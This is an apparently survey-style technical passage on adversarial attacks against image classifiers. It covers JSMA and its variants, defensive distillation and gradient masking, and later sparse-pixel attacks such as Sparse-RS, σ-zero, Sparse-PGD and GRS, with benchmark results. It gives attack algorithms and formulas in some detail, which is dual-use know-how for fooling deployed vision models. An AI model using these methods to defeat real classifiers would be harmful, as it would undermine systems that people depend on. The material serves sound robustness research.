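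Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changing 3.62% of pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels removes information, which makes it harder for the network to find evidence of another digit. The background may also matter, because most of an MNIST image is already black and leaves the attack little to darken. The choice of target probably matters too. Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions with no limit and counted only the easiest wrong class for each digit. On one of their MNIST networks, both versions always succeeded and changed only 17 or 18 pixels on average.

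The 97% figure also depends on the network. When Combey and colleagues repeated the brightening attack on their own LeNet with the same limit, it succeeded 87.34% of the time and changed 44.63 pixels on average. On a second, less accurate network, it succeeded 96.7% of the time. They attribute the difference to the first network being better trained. Accuracy on test digits can't be the whole explanation, because their first network scored 99.49%, barely above the original network's 99.41%, yet the attack succeeded about ten percentage points less often on it. The gap in accuracy was larger on training digits, at 99.98% against 98.93%.

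### Which digits resist

Success varied with both the original digit and the target digit. The digits 0, 2 and 8 were the hardest to disguise, and 1, 7 and 9 were the easiest. As targets, 1 and 7 were the hardest to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were the easiest.

A likely reason is that brightening can add strokes but never remove them. An attacker can add to a 1 until it has some of the features of an 8, but can't erase the loops of an 8 to make it a 1. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack. In the difficult cases, the attack had to change more pixels before the network stopped predicting the original class, but reaching the target from there took about as many pixels as in the easy cases. They connect this with the network's greater confidence in some classes than in others.

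To compare pairs of classes with a single number, they define a hardness measure. They run the attack with a series of limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and record two figures at each limit: the success rate τ and the mean share of pixels changed ε. The hardness of going from class s to class t is the area under the curve of ε against τ:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ.

They use only nine limits, so they approximate the area by joining the points with straight lines. Suppose three limits give success rates of 20%, 60% and 90%, with mean changes of 1%, 3% and 5% of the pixels. The area is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.0, where 2 and 4 are the average changes over the two intervals. A pair of classes that needed twice as many pixels for the same success rates would score 4.0.

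The measure has a flaw that Papernot and colleagues do not discuss. The area covers only the success rates that the attack reaches. If the attack never succeeded more than 10% of the time on some pair, and changed 10% of the pixels on average, the area would be at most 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. That pair would look easier to attack than the one in the example, although nine out of ten attempts failed. This matters little for a network that the attack fools 97% of the time, but it would matter for a well-defended one.

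### Predicting resistance before an attack

Hardness is available only after thousands of attacks, and a defender would like to know it in advance. For this purpose Papernot and colleagues propose the adversarial distance between an image x and a target t:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of pixels with a saliency score above zero) / (total number of pixels).

The scores come from the first round of the attack, so calculating them takes only one Jacobian. If 196 of the 784 pixels have a positive score, the distance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A value close to 1 means that the attack has few useful pixels to start from. The experiments used pairs of pixels instead of single pixels, to match the attack. The average distance over 1,000 digits for each combination of original and target class showed a pattern similar to that of hardness.

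That result supports using the distance as a rough guide to which classes are vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about single images, because averaging hides how much they vary. The formula also ignores the size of the scores. An image with 50 very influential pixels gets a higher distance than one with 200 pixels that barely matter, and so looks safer.

Papernot and colleagues then suggest defining a network's robustness as the smallest adversarial distance over a large set of images and targets. This number would measure only resistance to one attack at its starting point. A distance of 1 would mean that no pixel qualifies for brightening, but darkening pixels or faintly changing every pixel might still fool the network.

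### Retraining on the attack's own examples

Papernot and colleagues also tried a simple defence. They added 18,000 adversarial examples to the 60,000 MNIST training images, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and ran 9,000 new attacks on it. The success rate fell by 7.2%, to about 90%, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%. They called the analysis preliminary.

Combey and colleagues obtained a similar result by retraining with 20,000 added examples. The attack's success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%, and successful attacks had to change 54.48 pixels on average instead of 44.63. Accuracy on ordinary test digits fell slightly, to about 99.3%. Two stronger variants of the attack still succeeded about 85% of the time on the retrained network, down from 97% or more. Retraining made the attack harder in both studies, but it still succeeded on most attempts.

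### What people see

An attack on 32 pixels leaves white specks that anyone can notice on a black background. The altered images are adversarial examples only if people still recognise the digit. Papernot and colleagues tested this by asking 349 participants, recruited online, whether each image they saw showed a digit and, if so, which one.

People correctly labelled 95.3% of unaltered MNIST digits. They correctly labelled about 90% of images with up to 14.29% of the pixels changed, the most that the attack could change in the main test, and 71% of images with more pixels changed. When each altered pixel changed by at most 0.7 instead of the full 1, people labelled the digits about as well as the originals. But the attack then has to alter more pixels, so Papernot and colleagues used the full change.

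The study asked people what the digit was, not whether anything looked wrong with it, so it doesn't support a statement in their paper that people cannot perceive the perturbation. It does show that people usually still recognise the original digit. However, their error rate roughly doubled, from 4.7% to about 10%, so some of the attack's recorded successes must be images that people misread as well.

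Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) later reported more favourable results for typical attacks in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They ran JSMA on 75 digits against a network trained to resist attacks. It succeeded on 68 of them and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. People labelled the attacked digits correctly 97% of the time, against 95% for the originals, a difference that could be due to chance.

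Changing only a few pixels can still change the digit people see, though. A member of the same team edited the 75 digits by hand, trying to mislead both people and the network. These edits changed slightly fewer pixels than JSMA did, 4.48% on average, yet people gave the original label only 3% of the time. Someone who knows what a digit looks like can close a loop or cut a stroke with 35 pixels, whereas JSMA usually scatters its changes across pixels that affect the network's output but mean little to a person.

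Software can make such edits too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, took a digit, found a similar training image from another class, lined the two up and copied over parts of the difference. On 55 of 100 digits, at least 70% of the people who saw the result agreed on a new label. The successful edits changed a median of 25 pixels, fewer than JSMA's average of 32 and far below its limit of 112. A pixel limit loose enough for JSMA to work as reported therefore can't guarantee that an image keeps its original class, so a tester has to check the images.

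### Whether visible specks count

JSMA's images meet the wide definition that Gilmer and colleagues prefer, which includes any input designed to cause a mistake. Apart from the minority that people misread, they also meet the narrower requirement that a person still sees the original class. They fail only if the change must be invisible. Papernot and colleagues write that perturbations must remain indistinguishable to humans, but elsewhere they accept images that people classify correctly.

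Whether the specks matter to an attacker depends on the threat model. A person can recognise a speckled 3 as a 3 and still see that someone has tampered with it. If a program reads the digits and nobody looks at them, the specks don't matter.

Where someone does check, even a simple program may be able to detect the attack from the specks. Papernot and colleagues added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in each image. One isolated white pixel on a black background adds 4 to this total, 1 for each of its four neighbours. In their experiments the total was always higher for adversarial digits than for ordinary ones, though they warn that there is no reason to expect the test to work reliably in other settings.

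## Choices and failures in running the saliency-map attack

On MNIST digits, the saliency-map attack has needed to change anywhere from an average of 17 pixels to 180. On one kind of defended network, its success rate has been either near zero or near 100%. Much of this variation comes from four settings: whether pixels get brighter or darker, how much each one changes, which wrong class the attacker targets, and whether the derivatives are taken from the logits or the softmax probabilities.

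### Brighter or darker, in full or small steps

Brightening did much better than darkening in the original test on digits. Wiyatno and Xu also compared the two on other pictures, counting only the easiest wrong class. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, darkening changed 32.3 pixels on average and brightening changed 17.5. On CIFAR-10, darkening changed 19.3 colour values and brightening changed 15.5. But darkening's changes were smaller in Euclidean length (1.84 against 2.16 on CIFAR-10), probably because most of the pictures have dark backgrounds and a dark pixel can't get much darker.

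Setting each chosen pixel to pure white or black keeps the number of changed pixels low and avoids a rounding problem. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Carlini and Wagner point out that rounding can spoil an attack that relies on tiny changes. Rounding doesn't alter pure black or white, which are stored as exactly 0 and 255.

Wiyatno and Xu also tried steps of 0.1, with no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.5 in total. For one of their variants on MNIST, the average number of changed pixels rose from 14.9 to 31.5, while the Euclidean length of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71 and the success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%. An attacker who must avoid glaring white specks may prefer these settings. The test changed the step size and the cap together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

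### A fixed target or any wrong class

The original attack needs a target class, and a badly chosen target makes it slow. Wiyatno and Xu remove that requirement in a non-targeted variant that pushes the image away from its correct class. Let aᵢ now be the derivative of the correct class's output with respect to pixel i, and bᵢ the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. For brightening, the score is

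S(i) = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0; otherwise S(i) = |aᵢ| × bᵢ.

This is the original darkening formula with the correct class in place of the target class. The attack still scores pixels in pairs and stops as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label.

On MNIST, the non-targeted variant changed 18.8 pixels on average and the targeted attack changed 17.9. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 18.6 and 15.5. But the targeted averages come from attacking all nine wrong classes for each image and keeping the result that changed the fewest pixels, whereas the non-targeted variant ran once per image.

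Their maximal variant also removes the choice between brightening and darkening. At each step it looks for the pair of pixels and the class c that give the largest value of

−a_c × b_c,

where a_c is the pair's combined effect on class c and b_c its combined effect on all the other classes. The product is positive only when the two effects have opposite signs. If c is a wrong class, the attack moves both pixels in the direction that raises its output. If c is the correct class, it moves them in the direction that lowers it. A record of earlier moves keeps the attack from undoing them.

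This variant needed the fewest pixels on MNIST, 14.1 on average. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 it needed 18.8 and 19.1, more than plain brightening towards the easiest target. Having more options at each step doesn't guarantee that the attack will need fewer pixels, since it still picks whichever option looks best at that step. On a set of small colour traffic-sign images, Combey and colleagues found that the maximal variant succeeded 98.44% of the time and the non-targeted one 91.35%, but the maximal variant took about twice as long.

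Wiyatno and Xu's results of roughly 15 to 18 pixels on MNIST can't be compared directly with the 32 in the original paper, because the original average covers all nine wrong classes for each digit, while theirs covers only the easiest. Carlini and Wagner ran the targeted attack both ways on the same networks, and the table gives the average number of changes.

| Data and layer | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
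|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 |
| MNIST, softmax | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, logits | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Counting only the easiest class cuts the MNIST figures by more than 60% without any change to the attack. The original average also leaves out every attempt that did not succeed within 112 pixels, while Carlini and Wagner let the attack continue past that limit, so their averages include some very long runs.

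### Logits or softmax

Later papers disagree about which layer the original attack used. Papernot and colleagues used the logits, but they wrote their formulas in terms of F, the network's output probabilities, so readers can easily assume that they differentiated the softmax.

Carlini and Wagner also describe the original attack as using the logits. They say the attack's creators switched to the softmax when testing a defence called defensive distillation, and confirmed this to Carlini and Wagner. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless credit Carlini and Wagner with the softmax version, while Wiyatno and Xu credit them with the logit version. The papers also use different labels: Carlini and Wagner call the softmax version "JSMA-F", but Wiyatno and Xu use the minus sign for darkening pixels and call the softmax version that brightens them "JSMA+F".

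The softmax and logit versions choose pixels differently. With softmax, the other classes together lose exactly what the target gains, so the score is aᵢ² for any pixel that raises the target's probability. The logit version counts every other class equally, however unlikely it is. In an example from Carlini and Wagner, a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and that of the least likely class by 15. The logit version rejects this pixel, even though that class is too unlikely to compete with the target.

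Neither the softmax version nor the logit version is always better on undefended networks. In the table above, the softmax version needs fewer changes on MNIST and more on CIFAR-10. Wiyatno and Xu found a much larger gap on MNIST, where the softmax version needed 17.9 pixels for the easiest class and the logit version needed 52.0. The 52.0 is hard to reconcile with the 20 that Carlini and Wagner reported for the same kind of test, so a pixel count for the logit version means little without the network and code used.

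### Weighting the classes

Combey and colleagues keep the logits but weight each rival class by its current probability. Their weighted variant replaces bᵢ with

wᵢ = sum over the other classes k of F_k × ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ,

where F_k is the probability of class k and Z_k its logit. The score is aᵢ × |wᵢ|, or zero if aᵢ is negative or wᵢ positive.

Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.1, a rival has 0.9 and a third class has almost none. Brightening a pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 1 and the rival's at 3, and lowers the third class's at 10. The original attack adds the other classes' rates to get b = 3 − 10 = −7, and gives the pixel a score of 7. But brightening the pixel would lower the target's probability, because the rival's logit rises faster than the target's and the third class has almost no effect. Weighting each rate by its class's probability gives 0.9 × 3 − 0 ×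 10 = 2.7, which is positive, so the new score is zero.

A second variant, named after the Taylor approximation, also takes account of how far a pixel can still move. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, but the original score treats it like a black pixel with the same derivatives. The Taylor variant multiplies both factors by the remaining room:

S(i) = (1 − xᵢ)aᵢ × |(1 − xᵢ)wᵢ|,

with the same conditions on the signs. The pixel at 0.9 now scores a hundredth as much as the black one. In the pair version, each pixel's room multiplies its own derivatives before the attack adds them up.

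The next table gives results on test images for every wrong class, with at most 112 changes.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST changes | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.34% | 44.63 | 84.91% | 46.13 |
| Weighted | 96.98% | 38.10 | 94.99% | 38.82 |
| Taylor | 98.68% | 35.50 | 96.96% | 37.45 |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so the new variants' figures include difficult cases on which the original failed, and the real saving is probably larger than the difference between the averages. The extra multiplications take almost no time. For 1,000 MNIST digits attacked one at a time, the total time fell from 3,964 seconds with the original to 3,092 with the weighted variant and 2,797 with the Taylor variant.

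The Taylor variant's advantage over the ordinary attack can shrink when the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. Combey and colleagues trained a substitute for a traffic-sign classifier that returned only labels, then ran non-targeted attacks on the substitute. They made each attack change a fixed share of the values, because an image that only just fools the substitute often doesn't fool the real classifier. With softmax derivatives and 5% of the values changed, the ordinary attack fooled the real classifier on 76.3% of signs and the Taylor variant on 77.2%. The gap was wider with logits, where the ordinary attack reached 71.9% and the Taylor variant 77.9%.

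### The cost of searching pairs

An image with n values has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs, but a 224 by 224 colour photograph, with 150,528 values, has about 11.3 billion. A computer that scored a billion pairs per second would need 11 seconds for each round, and changing 1% of the values would take about 750 rounds, or more than two hours for one image.

Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why the attack should do worse on larger networks. Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet, where their network took images of 299 by 299 pixels. They estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations, a figure that counts each pair of input values twice, and recorded a success rate of 0%. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes the attack as too computationally demanding for ImageNet models. The 0% reflects the amount of computation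 the search requires and is not evidence that large networks resist changes to a few pixels.

Carlini and Wagner report that success drops dramatically when the attack takes the shortcut of choosing one value at a time instead of a pair, and Combey and colleagues also got better results from pairs. The logit version needs pairs because one value can make up for another's flaw. The softmax version shouldn't need them, because its score depends only on the target's derivative. The best pair is therefore always the two values with the largest derivatives, which a computer can find in one pass through the list.

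Sheatsley and colleagues use a single-value score that needs neither a target nor a direction. With a and b defined for the correct class, as in the non-targeted variant, it is

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ and bᵢ have the same sign; otherwise S(i) = |aᵢ| × bᵢ.

The attack changes the pixel value with the largest absolute score, brightening it if the score is positive and darkening it if the score is negative. On MNIST, it had to change 17% of the pixels to bring a network's accuracy below 1%, while the best of the 192 few-pixel attacks in the comparison needed to change 10%. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute this to the saliency map, because attacks that used a different map, or none, almost always did better.

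Finding the full Jacobian takes a lot of computation because it has an entry for every pairing of an input value with a class. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph and 1,000 classes, that is about 150 million derivatives. An attacker with a fixed target can avoid most of this work, because the score uses only the target logit's derivatives and the sum of the other logits' derivatives. One backward pass gives the target's derivatives, and a second gives the derivatives of all the logits added together. Subtracting the first result from the second gives the sum for the other classes, so two passes are enough however many classes there are. The maximal variant still needs each class's derivatives separately.

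### Defensive distillation

In 2015 Papernot, McDaniel and others proposed a defence that seemed to stop the attack almost completely, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. At temperature 100, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give almost equal probabilities of about 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330, while temperature 1 is the ordinary softmax. The defence has four steps:

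1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the training images through it at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

The recorded probabilities carry more information than a label alone. They can show, for example, that a particular 7 looks a little like a 1. Training a network on them was meant to make it fit its training data less rigidly and so have fewer blind spots.

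Defensive distillation at temperature 100 cut the saliency-map attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with the attack limited to 112 changes. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that FGSM's success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

### Why the gradient vanished

A network must produce logits about 100 times as large as usual to give a confident answer at temperature 100, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

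The effect on the softmax version follows from the derivative of the target's probability:

∂F_t/∂xᵢ = F_t × (∂Z_t/∂xᵢ − sum over all classes k of F_k × ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ).

If the target's logit is 10 below the top one, its probability F_t is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, which is small but usable. Multiplying the logits by 100 widens the gap to 1,000 and shrinks F_t to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which the computer rounds to zero. Every saliency score is then zero too, even if changing a few pixels would fool the network. Rounding can stop PGD in a similar way when the logits are large.

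Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. It is easy to mistake for robustness because the attack fails in both cases.

Wiyatno and Xu compared versions of the attack that compute the saliency map from softmax outputs with versions that compute it from logits. On an MNIST network distilled at temperature 100, each of the five softmax versions succeeded on 0.1% of images. Four of the five logit versions succeeded on 100%, and the fifth on 98.7%. The logit version that brightens pixels changed 37.1 pixels on average, compared with 52.0 on a network distilled at temperature 1. On CIFAR-10, the softmax versions succeeded on at most 5.0% of images and every logit version on 100%.

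Carlini and Wagner had already broken the defence in other ways. Their L2 attack, which uses logits, succeeded on every image, and the temperature had no effect on how much it had to change an MNIST digit (a correlation of −0.05). High-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one, but this took a κ of 40, twice the value that was enough between two ordinary networks. Distillation did make the L2 attack harder on CIFAR-10, where the average change for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60. That difference is bigger than "slightly worse", as Carlini and Wagner describe it, but 0.60 is still a small change to an image.

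Dividing the distilled network's logits by the temperature before the softmax undoes the scaling. Carlini and Wagner say that this fixes the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, but it did not fix FGSM, and they could not explain why.

### Whether the logit version really fails

Carlini and Wagner say that the logit version of the saliency-map attack also fails on distilled networks, which contradicts Wiyatno and Xu. Carlini and Wagner argue that because the attack counts every rival class equally and distillation magnifies the logits, small variations in very unlikely classes become large enough to make the attack reject useful pixels.

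Magnifying the logits cannot by itself change which pixels the attack picks. If every logit grows by a factor of 100, so do a and b. Their signs stay the same and every score grows by a factor of 10,000, so the ranking of pixels doesn't change. For the explanation to work, distillation must also change the logits relative to one another, for example by making those of unlikely classes vary more. That is possible, since the second network learns from different labels, but Carlini and Wagner show no measurement of it.

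They also give no separate success rate for the logit version on distilled networks, whereas Wiyatno and Xu report results on three datasets. The better evidence therefore indicates that the logit version does break the defence, at least when the attacker accepts the easiest wrong class and can change any number of pixels. Wiyatno and Xu give no figures for harder targets, where the logit version's flaw would matter more, so the two papers may disagree less than they appear to.

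## Stronger attacks that change only a few pixels

JSMA changes the pixels that look best at each step and never restores one to its original value. Later attacks search more widely and often fool a network with fewer changes, but a limit on the number of changed pixels (an L0 limit) makes any such search hard.

An attacker who may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image can choose them in about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways. Gradient methods work best when the search can move gradually from one allowed change to another. An L-infinity limit permits this because the average of two allowed changes is also allowed. Under a 20-pixel L0 limit, the average of two changes to separate sets of 20 pixels alters 40 pixels, which breaks the limit. PGD0, a version of PGD, takes an ordinary gradient step and then keeps only the largest changes. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) reports that PGD0 is very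 likely to get stuck.

Each allowed change can also be a jump from black to white, too large for a derivative to predict reliably.

Choosing which pixels to change seems harder for the attacker than choosing how to change them. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained a network against a one-step sparse attack in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. The network then classified 90.4% of images correctly under that attack but 0.0% under a much stronger one. Scaling down the one-step attack's changes never brought accuracy below 69.1%. They concluded that the one-step attack was picking the wrong pixels, not changing them by the wrong amount.

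### What an attack minimises and what it counts

For attacks that look for the smallest number of changes, testers usually report the median number of changes needed. For attacks with a fixed budget, such as 20 pixels, they report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly.

An attack's success depends on whether its limit counts pixels or colour values, as well as on the size of the limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) treat the two kinds of limit as separate threat models in *Sparse-RS*. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist changes with a small L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). The network misclassified 81.0% of images when the attack could change 24 pixels, but only 38.3% when it could change 24 colour values.

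### Early attempts

Carlini and Wagner built an L0 attack out of their L2 attack. It runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change seems to contribute least (judged by the gradient times the change), permanently restores that pixel to its original value, and repeats. When the L2 attack can no longer succeed by changing the remaining pixels, the L0 attack returns the last successful image. On ImageNet, where they could not run JSMA, they reached every target class they tried. The attack needed to change about ten times as many pixels as on MNIST, but ImageNet images have 114 times as many pixels.

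The one-pixel attack showed that changing a single pixel is sometimes enough to fool a classifier. It uses an evolutionary search, which varies a set of candidate changes and keeps the most successful. SparseFool treats the boundary between classes as locally flat and uses the L1 norm to keep the number of changes low, as Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*. But a small L1 norm doesn't guarantee that few pixels change. In Zhong and Liu's tests with a limit of 20 pixels, an undefended CIFAR-10 network had 17.5% robust accuracy against SparseFool and 0.0% against the best attacks.

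### Random search without gradients

One of those attacks was Sparse-RS, which uses only the scores that the model returns. For a budget of k pixels it works as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours, and give random extreme colours to the same number of new ones.
3. Query the model. Keep the swap if it reduced the correct class's lead over the next class, and undo it otherwise.
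4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the queries run out.

The search swaps fewer pixels at a time as it goes on. With a budget of 50 pixels on ImageNet, the number falls from about eight to one.

Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of a 224-by-224 photograph. Limited to that many pixels and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS fooled an undefended ResNet-50, a widely used network design, on 94.6% of the images the network had classified correctly. Half of all attacks needed 150 queries or fewer. PGD0 did worse despite having full access to the gradients: the network remained correct on 18.8% of all images under PGD0, compared with 4.2% under Sparse-RS. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the discrete set of allowed changes, which a random search can handle by proposing only allowed ones.

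### A smooth substitute for the pixel count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, keep the gradient and replace the count with something it can work on. Their attack, σ-zero, looks for the smallest number of changed colour values. It counts a change of size r as

r² / (r² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and no change as 0. The total is close to the L0 norm when the changes are large, but it varies smoothly, so gradient descent can reduce it.

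The attack divides this total by the number of input values, adds a loss, and minimises the sum. The loss is at least 1 while the label is correct and 0 once it is wrong, so it dominates until the image fools the model. After that, only the total matters. This removes the need for the constant c, which Carlini and Wagner had to find separately for each image.

On its own, the smooth count tends to leave tiny changes all over the image, so after every step σ-zero cancels all changes smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image fools the model, and falls otherwise. The attack keeps the successful image with the fewest changes.

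On an undefended ImageNet network, σ-zero changed a median of 5 colour values and took 1.2 seconds per image. The closest rival changed 7 values and took 232 seconds. Images that the network already misclassified count as needing no changes, which lowers both medians. On two adversarially trained MNIST networks, whose images have only one value per pixel, σ-zero's medians were 16 and 9. In Wiyatno and Xu's tests, JSMA needed an average of 17 or 18 changes even on an undefended network.

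### Sparse-PGD and sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD changes a fixed number of pixels, k, and chooses their colours separately from their locations. It gives every pixel a proposed colour change and a score, then changes only the k pixels with the highest scores. At each step, it updates the colours with an ordinary PGD step, limited only by the valid range from 0 to 1, and moves the scores along their own gradient.

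Selecting the k highest-scoring pixels has no useful derivative, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the selection unchanged. Sparse-PGD therefore ignores the selection when it computes the gradient, and treats each score as if it smoothly controlled how much of that pixel's colour change is applied. If the selected pixels stay the same for three steps and the attack hasn't succeeded, it draws new random scores.

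There are two versions, and neither is better on every network. The projected version updates the colours of only the selected pixels, which refines the current choice. The unprojected version updates every pixel's colour, so it explores more widely.

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the unprojected version, the projected version and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. Like AutoAttack, it counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. One CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD0 had 61.1% robust accuracy under PGD0 with 20 pixels, but 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack.

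Gradient masking is common when attacks change only a few pixels. On a network trained on Sparse-PGD's adversarial examples, robust accuracy was 84.6% and 81.7% under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, but 61.8% under Sparse-RS. On several networks trained against L2 attacks, Sparse-PGD was stronger than Sparse-RS.

### How far to trust a derivative

In the ensemble, Sparse-PGD accepts every move it makes, including those that weaken the attack, while Sparse-RS rejects such moves but picks its candidates without using the gradient. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), from November 2026, uses the gradient to propose swaps and the true loss to decide whether to keep them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) develops the attack from a bound on how inaccurate a derivative can be for a single pixel.

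The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the attack succeeds when it drops below zero. If a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the margin's gradient there is (−1, 0.5, 2), the attacker should raise the first channel to 1 and lower the other two to 0. Based on the gradient, this should lower the margin by 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.85.

The prediction would be exact if the gradient stayed constant as the colour changed. Let λ be the fastest rate at which it can change and C the number of colour channels. Then

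|true change − predicted change| ≤ λ × C / 2.

This is because the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance the colour has moved. Adding up these changes gives at most λ/2 times the squared length of the colour's move, and that squared length is at most C because none of the C channels can move by more than 1.

If λ is 1, the prediction in the example can be off by up to 1.5, so the margin must fall by at least 1.35. If λ is 2, the prediction can be off by up to 3, so the margin might rise. Predictions are much more reliable for small changes, because shrinking a change 32-fold shrinks the predicted effect 32-fold but the error bound about 1,000-fold. This helps explain why gradients work so well for PGD under a tight L-infinity limit.

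Nobody knows λ for a real network, and many networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so the paper measures the errors directly. It pauses a search, tries every possible new pixel and compares the true changes in the margin with the predicted ones. Before step 1,000, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. It was negative on an undefended CIFAR-10 network (−0.09) and on two trained against sparse attacks (−0.29 and −0.13).

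The gradient's predictions can be least reliable for the pixels with the largest predicted effects. On two defended ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that changing the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05. On two defended CIFAR-10 networks, changing the top pixels did lower the margin, but only by about a fifth or a sixth as much as predicted.

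### Five rules for using the gradient

GRS starts like Sparse-RS, with k random pixels in random colours, and swaps fewer pixels at a time as it goes on. The measurements led to five rules for the swaps:

1. Keep a swap only if it lowers the true margin.
2. Favour new pixels with a large predicted effect, but only loosely.
3. Follow the gradient more closely when choosing which pixels to restore.
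4. Set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1 according to the sign of the gradient, and don't adjust it afterwards.
5. Don't propose the same pixel again until a swap has succeeded.

Checking the true margin matters most by far. When GRS accepted every swap instead, robust accuracy on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 rose from 3.3% to 27.3%. A simplified model shows why the check helps. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, the budget is 20, and the attack needs ten helpful pixels at once. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every move succeeds at most once in about 70 million steps, while a search that swaps pixels at random but keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

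GRS picks new pixels at random, with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a pixel's predicted effect exceeds the average and T is a temperature. A pixel four standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as an average one at a temperature of 4, and 55 times as likely at a temperature of 1. Some ImageNet pixels have extreme scores, so a low temperature makes the attack repeatedly propose the same few misleading pixels. On the images used to choose the settings, lowering the temperature for new pixels from 4 to 1 weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one network and from 7.8% to 11.0% on another.

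The gradient is a better predictor for pixels that the attack has already changed. On four defended ImageNet networks, the predicted and true effects of restoring a pixel had a rank correlation (which compares order, not size) of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with only 0.06 to 0.12 for adding a pixel. GRS therefore uses a temperature of 1 when it picks which pixels to restore, favouring those that seem to contribute least.

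The sign of the gradient helps somewhat in choosing a pixel's colour. A colour pixel has eight extreme colours, so a random guess at the best one is right 12.5% of the time. The sign gave the best colour 26% to 36% of the time on the nine defended CIFAR-10 networks and 15% to 23% of the time on ImageNet. In an earlier version of GRS, replacing the sign with random colours raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points.

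The ban on repeats is needed because the gradient, and so the ranking, stays the same until a swap succeeds. Removing the ban raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points on one network trained against sparse attacks and by 1.1 to 2.0 points on three ImageNet networks, but made little difference on most of the others.

### How few pixels are enough

The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of some of the networks compared, with 10,000 steps or queries per attack. The ImageNet images have 50,176 pixels.

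| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 8.7 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 10 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks (weakest of five) | 20 | 8.7 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks (weakest of four) | 20 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
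| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks (strongest of four) | 20 | 15.4 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (stronger of two) | 20 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
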